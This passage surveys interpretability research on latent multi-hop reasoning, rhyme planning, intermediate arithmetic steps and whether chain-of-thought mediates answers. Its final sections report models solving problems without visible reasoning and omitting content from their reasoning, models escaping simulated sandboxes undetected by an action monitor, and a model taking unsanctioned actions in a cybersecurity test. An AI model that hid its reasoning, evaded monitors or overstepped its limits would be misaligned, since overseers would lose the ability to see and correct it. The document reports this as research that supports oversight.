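However, the networks do not seem to solve the task in two steps. Lin and colleagues analysed a simpler model that gives every output word a score for each input word and adds up the scores. It succeeded and failed in much the same pattern as GPT-2. The scores below are invented to show how the simpler model works.

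| Input word | Stevie Wonder | Michael Jackson | Lula | Katherine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superstition" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| singer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| mother | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

"Singer" raises the scores of all singers, and "mother" raises those of all mothers. "Lula" scores highest only because "Superstition" adds 1 to her score, although no training example connects her with the song. The identity examples make the row for Stevie Wonder raise the scores of both "Stevie Wonder" and "Lula". Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which rows share patterns, so the row for "Superstition", which also has to raise the score of "Stevie Wonder", comes to raise that of "Lula" somewhat as well. At test time, the model therefore goes directly from the song to the mother. Without the identity examples, "Superstition" does not raise Lula's score, and she and Katherine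 tie.

Lin and colleagues found signs of the same direct link in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the middle relation, such as one asking for the city where a novel, rather than its author, was born. After fine-tuning, the models gave the author's birthplace a higher probability, especially for two-hop questions that they now answered correctly. This is consistent with a shortcut, but a model could also produce this result by treating the prompt as a question about the author and then taking both steps.

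Stronger regularisation, through smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights, improved accuracy on the harder versions of the task. It also brought the activation for "the singer of 'Superstition'" closer to the one for "Stevie Wonder", as a two-step process would require.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

If models resolve one hop after another, each bridge entity should appear before the entities that depend on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with up to four hops, using the same Patchscopes prompt as Biran and colleagues. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

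| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge at subject | GPT-J: answer at last token | Llama 3 8B: first bridge at subject | Llama 3 8B: answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, and in this case it remained after they filtered out noisy readings. On three-hop questions, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity but before the second in both models. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity also appeared before the answer on average on four-hop questions, although the model answered only 42 of these correctly. Liu and colleagues saw no inversion on two-hop questions, so their results do not contradict the order Biran and colleagues reported.

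Models may recall candidates and then extract the answer, rather than work through the hops in a strict chain. Under this proposal, early MLP layers make many related entities more likely at once, including some from later hops, and deeper attention layers select the answer. The last few words of a question may be enough to start this recall. For instance, a long question that ends by asking for a continent leaves only a few candidates, whatever the earlier hops are.

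One experiment tested whether early recall affects the answer by adding noise to the subject and copying single activations from that run into the clean one. In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens lowered the right answer's probability more than disrupting the subject did, particularly on questions with more hops. In Llama 3, disrupting the subject had a much larger effect. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on an early guess based on the end of the question.

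This may also explain why Yao and colleagues found such an orderly sequence. They assigned their relations at random, so a question's last words gave few clues to the answer. Real facts have many correlations that a model can use to guess the answer. An answer that is readable early may be only such a guess, which the model later confirms by taking the steps in order.

### Replacing the bridge entity in Claude

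Researchers can test directly whether a model uses the bridge entity by replacing it and checking whether the answer changes to match. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built an attribution graph, which maps how learned features contribute to an output. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A model can therefore use both a two-step route and a shortcut on the same question.

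In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extended this kind of test to 50 two-hop prompts. It used the same J-lens swap that changed the answer from "8" to "6" by replacing "spider" with "ant". For each prompt, the researchers replaced the bridge entity with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer then matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

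The vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", and the vector for "ant" some of "6", in which case swapping them would replace the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contained "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The animal swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that later layers use the animal to look up the number.

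The broader swap experiment, in which 76 of 192 trials gave the predicted answer, supports the same conclusion. When replacing "France" with "China" changes the capital, the language and the continent, the objection holds only if the vector for "France" contains part of each of these answers. A simpler explanation is that different later computations use the same representation of the country.

The model might also represent the bridge entity outside the J-lens vectors, so the researchers built a second representation without the lens. For a bridge entity such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all bridge entities. They split the result into a part made from 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the result's variance, and a remainder. The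 table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What they swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Changing the remainder can lead later layers to write the new entity into the J-lens directions, which accounts for most of the remainder's effect. When the researchers prevented this by holding those directions at their values from the unmodified run, the effect nearly disappeared, as shown in the last row. Most of the information about the bridge entity therefore lies outside the J-lens part, but the model mainly uses the small share inside it to answer.

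Another experiment removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Over the widest range, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Performance also fell sharply on translation, summarising and open-ended trivia questions, so the effect was not specific to two-hop questions.

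### How many hops recent models can manage

Interventions show how a model reaches some of its answers, but they don't measure how often it can answer two-hop questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) measured this with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. Greenblatt chose facts with little connection to one another, to make shortcuts difficult, and designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent.

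| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro's figures are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its replies and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

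Greenblatt obtained the figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 by adding filler tokens after each question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer. The filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. It raised Opus 4's two-hop score from 17 to 31 per cent. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but each position still passes through the same number of layers, so having too few layers cannot be the only reason for the original failures.

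Models also do better when they can recall facts in parallel rather than in sequence. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. They did worse when asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which requires a lookup after the sum. Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly 80 per cent of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

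Much of the difficulty seems to come from retrieving the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop questions. With tables, the model only has to match text at each hop, so it can follow a longer chain than when it has to recall each fact from its weights.

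## Planned words and intermediate numbers

In a two-hop question, the hidden step is a fact the model has to look up. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, the hidden step may be a choice, because the model can select the last word of a line before writing the rest. It could also write the line word by word and choose a rhyming word only at the end. Both methods can produce a good rhyme, so the finished couplet does not show which one the model used.

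### Changing a rhyme before the line exists

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

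When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The model also changed the sentence structure, since "like a starving" would not lead naturally to "habit". They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and injected it at each token in turn while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". The last word changed only when they did this at the newline.

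In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

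### Readable at the newline, used elsewhere

Outside researchers cannot repeat this experiment on Claude, but they can look for the same newline plan in open models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for it in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, using only linear probes and activation patching.

They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write about eight tokens after the newline. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, probes at the newline did much better than that, and in the largest model of each family they also clearly beat probes at the next token. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

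For the patching test, they paired first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". They copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when one token's activations were replaced in every layer.

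| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching one layer at a time showed that Gemma-3-27B moved information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. In its early layers, only patches at the last word worked. Around layer 30 of 62, these stopped working and patches at the newline began to work, peaking at 63 per cent in layer 33. Gemma's 85 per cent in the table is consistent with this, because replacing the last word in every layer also changes what the newline receives from it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patches at the last word worked throughout, and patches at the newline had almost no effect at any layer.

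In those two models, researchers can decode the rhyme at the newline, but the models do not rely on it there. The newline token can attend to the last word and pick up information about its sound, even if no later computation uses that copy. Later tokens can get the same information directly from the last word. A null result from patching often leaves open whether the patch could have worked at all, but Gemma-3-27B serves as a positive control because the same intervention at the same kind of token changed its rhymes most of the time.

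Redundancy is the main alternative explanation. A patch at the newline leaves the original rhyme intact at the last word, so a model that uses both positions might be unaffected by the change. However, a late patch at the last word leaves much of the original rhyme information at the newline, and Qwen and Llama still rhymed according to the patched state at the last word. The newline copy might still act as a backup if the last word were unavailable, but neither patch tests this.

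Ma and Rui traced Gemma's handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, through which the newline attends to the last word. Patching the three heads with the strongest attention did almost nothing, but patching all five changed 46 per cent of the rhymes, so the heads seem to work together, as in the AND case described earlier. Path patching, which changed only what the heads copied from the last word, changed 57 per cent of the rhymes. That is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole newline activation, which peaked at 63 per cent. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. These estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95 per cent interval for the 63 per cent peak is 48 to 78 per cent.

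*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) supports the general pattern with a larger comparison. It steered 23 open models by adding the average difference between activations for two rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ick" and "-ain". Steering at the last word worked in all of them, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Gemma2 9B is much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone does not determine whether a model uses the newline.

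Very small models do not appear to use the newline to plan rhymes. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with that of a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Injecting a feature for a particular word at the newline usually made that word the first in the next line without changing the rhyme. The injected features may have been poor candidates for a plan, because Jacopin chose them by the words they promote as output. The whole-stream patch does not depend on choosing features, but it provides no evidence about models as large as Claude.

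### Does the planned word shape the words before it?

A model may represent a rhyming word in advance without using it to shape the text that leads up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two requirements for planning. The representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning).

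In their simplest test, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and a model that has planned the word "accountant" should continue with "an" rather than "a". Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold often corrected wrong articles. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features work partly by activating others that promote "an".

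The results for couplets were less clear. Steering at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen3 models adopt a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, a substantial rate given that they rhymed in at most about 60 per cent of ordinary couplets. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of each second line and had the steered model supply it again. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after a line written under steering than after the original line.

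Maar and colleagues used a different test and reached a more positive conclusion, that even models with 1 billion parameters plan. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the preceding line, and asked each model to finish them. All 23 models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, even without a line to rhyme with.

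The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model generated the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the context. The test without the first line can detect such a contribution, but it cannot show when the model began preparing the last word. The words "bathed in golden" make "light" likely even if the model began preparing the phrase only a few words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen3 models usually began the second line with little planning, and that they retrieved the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second.

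*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more specific intervention, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, that changed a word before the rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model replied "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens, which reads words from mid-layer activations, already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers swapped the lens vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning" in place of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". This is direct evidence of backward planning, though from a single couplet. Because the researchers applied the swap at every token, the result doesn't show whether the plan is located at the newline.

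### From 21 to 42 to 49

The intermediate steps are easier to specify in advance for arithmetic. A model that works through "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in order has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. A continuous-thought model can spread these steps over several forward passes, but an ordinary transformer that answers immediately has to fit them into one.

The Anthropic researchers used the Jacobian lens to track the three numbers through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5, which they numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. None of the numbers was readable in the first third of the model, and then all three began to rise in the rankings together. The number 21 reached first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

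Since the numbers rose together at first, the readouts alone could reflect several guesses that the model considered at once. An experiment in the appendix tested whether the model uses the values in this order. To replace 21 with another value v, the researchers used mean-difference patching at a single layer, averaging over many prompts whose first sum was v or 21:

h_patched = h + mean(v) − mean(21).

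For example, if v is 25, the answer should change to 25 × 2 + 7 = 57. Each patch's score was the logit difference between the new answer and 49.

Replacing 21 changed the answer around layer 71 but not in earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 changed it around layer 79, and replacing 49 changed it only in the last few layers. The simplest explanation for why replacing 21 had no effect in later layers is that the model had already used it to compute 42. These results are much stronger evidence of sequential computation than the rankings, although they come from one form of arithmetic expression.

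In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers tested the same calculation by swapping lens vectors.

| Swap | Result |
|---|---|
| 42 to 63 | 70, which is 63 + 7 |
| 21 to 63 | 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7 |
| 17 or 4 to another number | Almost no effect |

The number 63 led to different answers depending on which value it replaced, so its vector was not simply pushing the model towards a fixed output. The result for "doubled" suggests that the model combined "times" and "2" into one operation. Changing 17 or 4 made almost no difference, so the model seems to carry out the first addition without the representations that the lens reads.

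### Inside a single sum

The sequence from 21 to 49 does not show how the model computes each number. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

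The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped with problems that do not look like sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the year before the journal's founding. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

An earlier study had found an even more fragmented process. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems with two numbers, such as 226 − 68. They patched in activations from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and scored each component by

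E = ½[(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)],

where r is the original answer, r′ is the other problem's answer, and P and P\* are probabilities before and after the patch. Because P(r′) starts near zero, a tiny absolute rise can dominate this score. If P(r′) rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while P(r) falls from 0.9 to 0.6 (invented numbers), the two terms are 9 and 0.5. They therefore also checked the selected components together, replacing everything else with average activations, and these components retained 96 per cent of the model's performance.

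About 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough in the middle and late MLP blocks. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an operand being in a certain range. Each raises the logit of 158 a little, directly or through later neurons, and together they make 158 the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

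This is compatible with the ordered steps in Opus 4.5. The neuron study used problems with one operation, which have no intermediate result, so it could not test for a sequence. Patching Opus shows that it uses 21 before 42, but the result would be the same whether it computed 21 with a general algorithm or a collection of heuristics. In (4 + 5) * 3, Lindsey and colleagues saw both the sequence of steps and the mechanism within a step. The features that add 4 and 5 pushed the model towards saying "9", but they also passed the 9 on to the multiplication, and other features that recognised the type of expression helped the model continue to 27.

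## Whether written reasoning carries the answer

Claude Opus 4.5 can work out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without writing down 21 or 42. If it does write them before answering "49", it may get the answer from the written numbers or from an internal calculation, and the text looks the same either way. In mediation analysis, the chain of thought is a possible mediator between question and answer, and any influence of the question that does not pass through it is a bypass.

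Researchers can test whether written reasoning carries the answer by changing the text. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues swapped reasoning text between runs and found that its content accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in final accuracy. Zhao, Sun and colleagues concluded that models often write reasoning they do not perform internally. Both can be true, because the text as a whole can determine the answer even if the model ignores many of its steps. Researchers patch the activations at the reasoning tokens to find out how a model uses the text.

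### Replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran models on the same question with and without a chain of thought. In the run with reasoning, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, with activations from the other run. They then measured how far the log probability of the reference answer fell. Replacing that many activations anywhere might harm the answer, so they also patched random sets of other tokens of the same size and averaged the results. If x is the prompt with reasoning and y the reference answer, the two drops are

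Δ_cot = max(0, log P(y | x) − log P(y | x, reasoning tokens patched))

Δ_ctrl = max(0, log P(y | x) − log P(y | x, random other tokens patched)).

The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) combines them:

CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl).

It is 0 when patching the reasoning does no more harm than patching other tokens, and 1 when only the reasoning matters. With invented drops of 0.6 and 0.2, the CMI is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, so a high CMI does not necessarily mean a large effect. (Below a total drop of 0.0001, the researchers set the index to 0.)

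The table shows results for six of the eleven models tested on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Model | Average CMI across layers | Share of layers with a CMI above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
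| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suspect that the smaller model did better because it was trained for reasoning. Scores also varied by task. DialoGPT-large, a Microsoft chatbot model, averaged 0.01 on StrategyQA but 0.37 on 20 GSM8K maths problems, with scores ranging from 0 on five of them to 0.87 on one.

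The low scores are weak evidence that the model bypasses its written reasoning. Attention can move information out of the reasoning tokens in early layers, as it moved the decisive information from "webs" to "is" in the spider example. Patching the reasoning tokens in later layers would then have no effect, even though the answer came from the text. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

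The reasoning in the prompts came from the datasets, so the experiment tests whether a model uses reasoning it is given, not whether it uses its own. The prompt without reasoning is also shorter, so a position that holds reasoning in one run can hold the words "Final answer" in the other. The index was almost always 0 on ten questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but those prompts contained only the instruction to think step by step, so there was no reasoning for the model to bypass. The published results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which may be a copying error.

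*post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes a more direct test of the bypass. The test alters the answer a model has formed before it starts to reason, then measures how often the final answer changes. Such a change shows that the early answer influences the final one, but the influence might pass through the text, because a model with a different early answer may write different reasoning. Holding the text fixed would separate this effect from any influence that bypasses the text.

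### Moving a reasoning state into a direct answer

Patching in the opposite direction tests what the reasoning tokens' activations contain. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve the 1,319 GSM8K test problems step by step. In a second run, they told the models to give only the final number. They copied the activation at one reasoning token from the first run into the last position of the second prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

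Llama solved 84.6 per cent of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7 per cent when answering directly. Qwen solved 89.2 per cent with written reasoning and 19.8 per cent when answering directly. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5 per cent of problems in Llama and 99.7 per cent in Qwen, including many that the models had got wrong with written reasoning.

Those last figures come from patching every reasoning token at about half the layers, which gives some 1,600 attempts for a chain of 100 tokens in Llama. The share of patches that worked is more informative. For Llama, 31 per cent worked in the middle layers, 30 per cent in the late ones and 20 per cent in the early ones. Patches from verbs worked 42 per cent of the time, and patches from numbers used in a calculation only 13 per cent. Patches also worked more often when the original reasoning had reached the right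 answer.

What the model wrote after the patch suggests why so many succeeded.

| Output of Llama after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Equations with little text | 51.8% |
| Abbreviated reasoning | 36.6% |
| An answer alone | 10.8% |

When the patched model still gave only an answer, it was right about as rarely as without a patch. Most successes therefore came from patches that made it write out its working despite the instruction not to. In one problem, a plane covers 1,200 miles in three hours, and the task is to find how many more hours it needs to fly another 2,000 miles. In its original reasoning, Llama correctly found 5 hours and then wrongly subtracted 3. A patch taken from the word "Rate", well before that mistake, made the model write out the calculation again and stop at 5.

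The activation at "Rate" may contain part of the solution, or it may mainly carry the instruction to reason step by step. The effect of position fits the second explanation, because patching worked best from early tokens, which come before most of the calculation. When the model had room to write a longer continuation, patching from one early location, the same for every problem, let it solve up to 80 per cent of them. No single location in the last three-quarters of the text let it solve more than 24 per cent.

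Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7 per cent of those patches still worked. This control shows that the content of the activation matters, but it doesn't show whether that content is the solution or an instruction to reason. Copying activations from the reasoning on a different problem could distinguish the two, because those activations would carry the instruction but the wrong solution.

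### An ablation on 32 problems

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) includes such a control. The researchers copied attention-head outputs from a run with reasoning into a direct-answer run of Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the position just after "The answer is". Patching single heads had little effect, so the researchers patched several together. Outputs from the same problem moved the model's predictions closest to those it made with reasoning. Outputs from another problem helped less, and random values did not help.

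They then switched off the selected heads to test whether the model needed them. The study covered only 32 simple word problems, so each one counts for about 3 percentage points. The table shows the number of correct answers. "Random activations" means the researchers chose heads by their response to random values.

| Heads switched off | With written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
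| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen by patching from the same problem | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chosen by patching from another problem | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chosen using random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The score fell from 21 to 0, but it also fell to 4 when the zeroed heads were chosen using random activations. The two results differ on only four problems, and if both sets of heads mattered equally, all four would still favour the same set one time in eight. Both sets may contain heads that the model needs to produce coherent output. The model's errors are consistent with this, since it often failed to reach "The answer is", copied from the worked example in the prompt or garbled its numbers. Setting the heads to zero may also have disrupted the model more than was needed to remove their information.

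Dura and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the overlap with other functions, and they describe the heads as supporting reasoning, not as a pure reasoning circuit. Even that description goes somewhat beyond what results from one small model can support. The study is better treated as a source of hypotheses than as evidence about how written reasoning works.

### When an edit changes how the model uses the text

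These experiments assume that a model uses its reasoning in the same way after an intervention as before it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave the model 256 additions of three-digit numbers, each with reasoning in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning was "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546".

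The researchers changed one number in a step, such as the second 511 to 611, and looked at what the model wrote next. It would write 641 if it used the edited number and 541 if it did not. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the edit 39.3 per cent of the time on average. Even when it just had to copy the final sum into its answer, it followed the edit only about half the time.

The researchers also let the model continue after an edit and classified 60 of the continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3 per cent of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3 per cent. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding an unnecessary step or by ignoring what it had written. The corrections are hard to interpret because a model may make them by checking the sum or by detecting a conflict with an answer it already has.

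For the second addition (511 + 30 in the example), they tested whether the edit itself had changed how the model worked. Normally, the model followed an edit to this step 21.1 per cent of the time. This rose to 73.3 per cent when they fixed its attention to patterns recorded on unedited problems. With patterns from edited problems, the figure was 14.7 per cent, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. Editing the text alone would have suggested that the model rarely uses this number, when the edit had apparently shifted the model's attention elsewhere.

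Here, the intervention makes a route that the model may normally use look unimportant. Planted pathways cause the opposite error, in which an intervention makes an unused route look important. Kang and colleagues conclude that it may be very hard in general to confirm by experiment which mechanism a model uses when nobody intervenes.

Their attention experiment partly answers this objection, because it measured the side effect and largely removed it. However, a run that combines normal attention with an abnormal number is also unnatural. A better answer is to replace a step with something the model might have written anyway. *Thought Branches* (2025) does this by having the model regenerate the reasoning from a chosen point many times and comparing the distributions of its answers. The model writes the new text itself, so the text contains no planted error that could change how the model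 works.

A model can also restate a removed step later in its reasoning, so *Thought Branches* keeps resampling until similar content no longer appears. Statements that set out a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. The same study found that a hint in the prompt can influence the reasoning without the model mentioning it. The influence builds gradually in the text and persists after the researchers remove the hint.

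Resampling cannot test every step. A capable model asked for 111 + 400 will write 511 almost every time, which leaves no natural alternative to compare. Patching with controlled attention remains useful for such steps. The objection is a good reason to distrust a single kind of edit, but not to give up causal tests. If resampling and patching agreed, the result would be much stronger evidence than either alone, because they disturb the model in different ways.

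### What models can solve without writing

Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because a model may be able to do it with or without written steps. On harder problems, a model is more likely to need the written steps and so less likely to bypass them. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, solved fewer than one in ten GSM8K problems without written reasoning, though newer models can solve far more that way.

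Whether a model's written reasoning carries its answer matters for monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition comes from the *Technical primer* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organisation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. If the decisive reasoning never appears in the text, that review can miss it.

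Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

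Reading only a model's actions does not fully substitute for reading its reasoning. The institute told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure is for a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

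*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than previous Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor can therefore no longer assume that a model must write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, though neither result shows that these models ignore the reasoning they do write.

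### Checking what an audit reads

Lindsey cites this as a reason to develop white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly. Developers also use such methods after an incident. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what this behaviour revealed about the model's alignment. A model's written reasoning may not show what the model represented when it acted.

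Auditors can read activations with probes or the Jacobian lens, which usually return a label or a list of words, or with a natural language autoencoder, which returns a description. The autoencoder uses one network to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations, so the text tends to include whatever matters most for the reconstruction. However, a description can contain a false detail and still produce a close match.

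A reading of this kind is a hypothesis, which auditors can test by intervening. Suppose the activations indicate that a model regards a scenario as a test. An auditor can remove the direction that represents this, as in amnesic probing, and run the scenario again. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor can instead edit the description, for example from "this is a test" to "this is real", and add the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation:

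h_patched = h + rebuilt(edited text) − rebuilt(original text).

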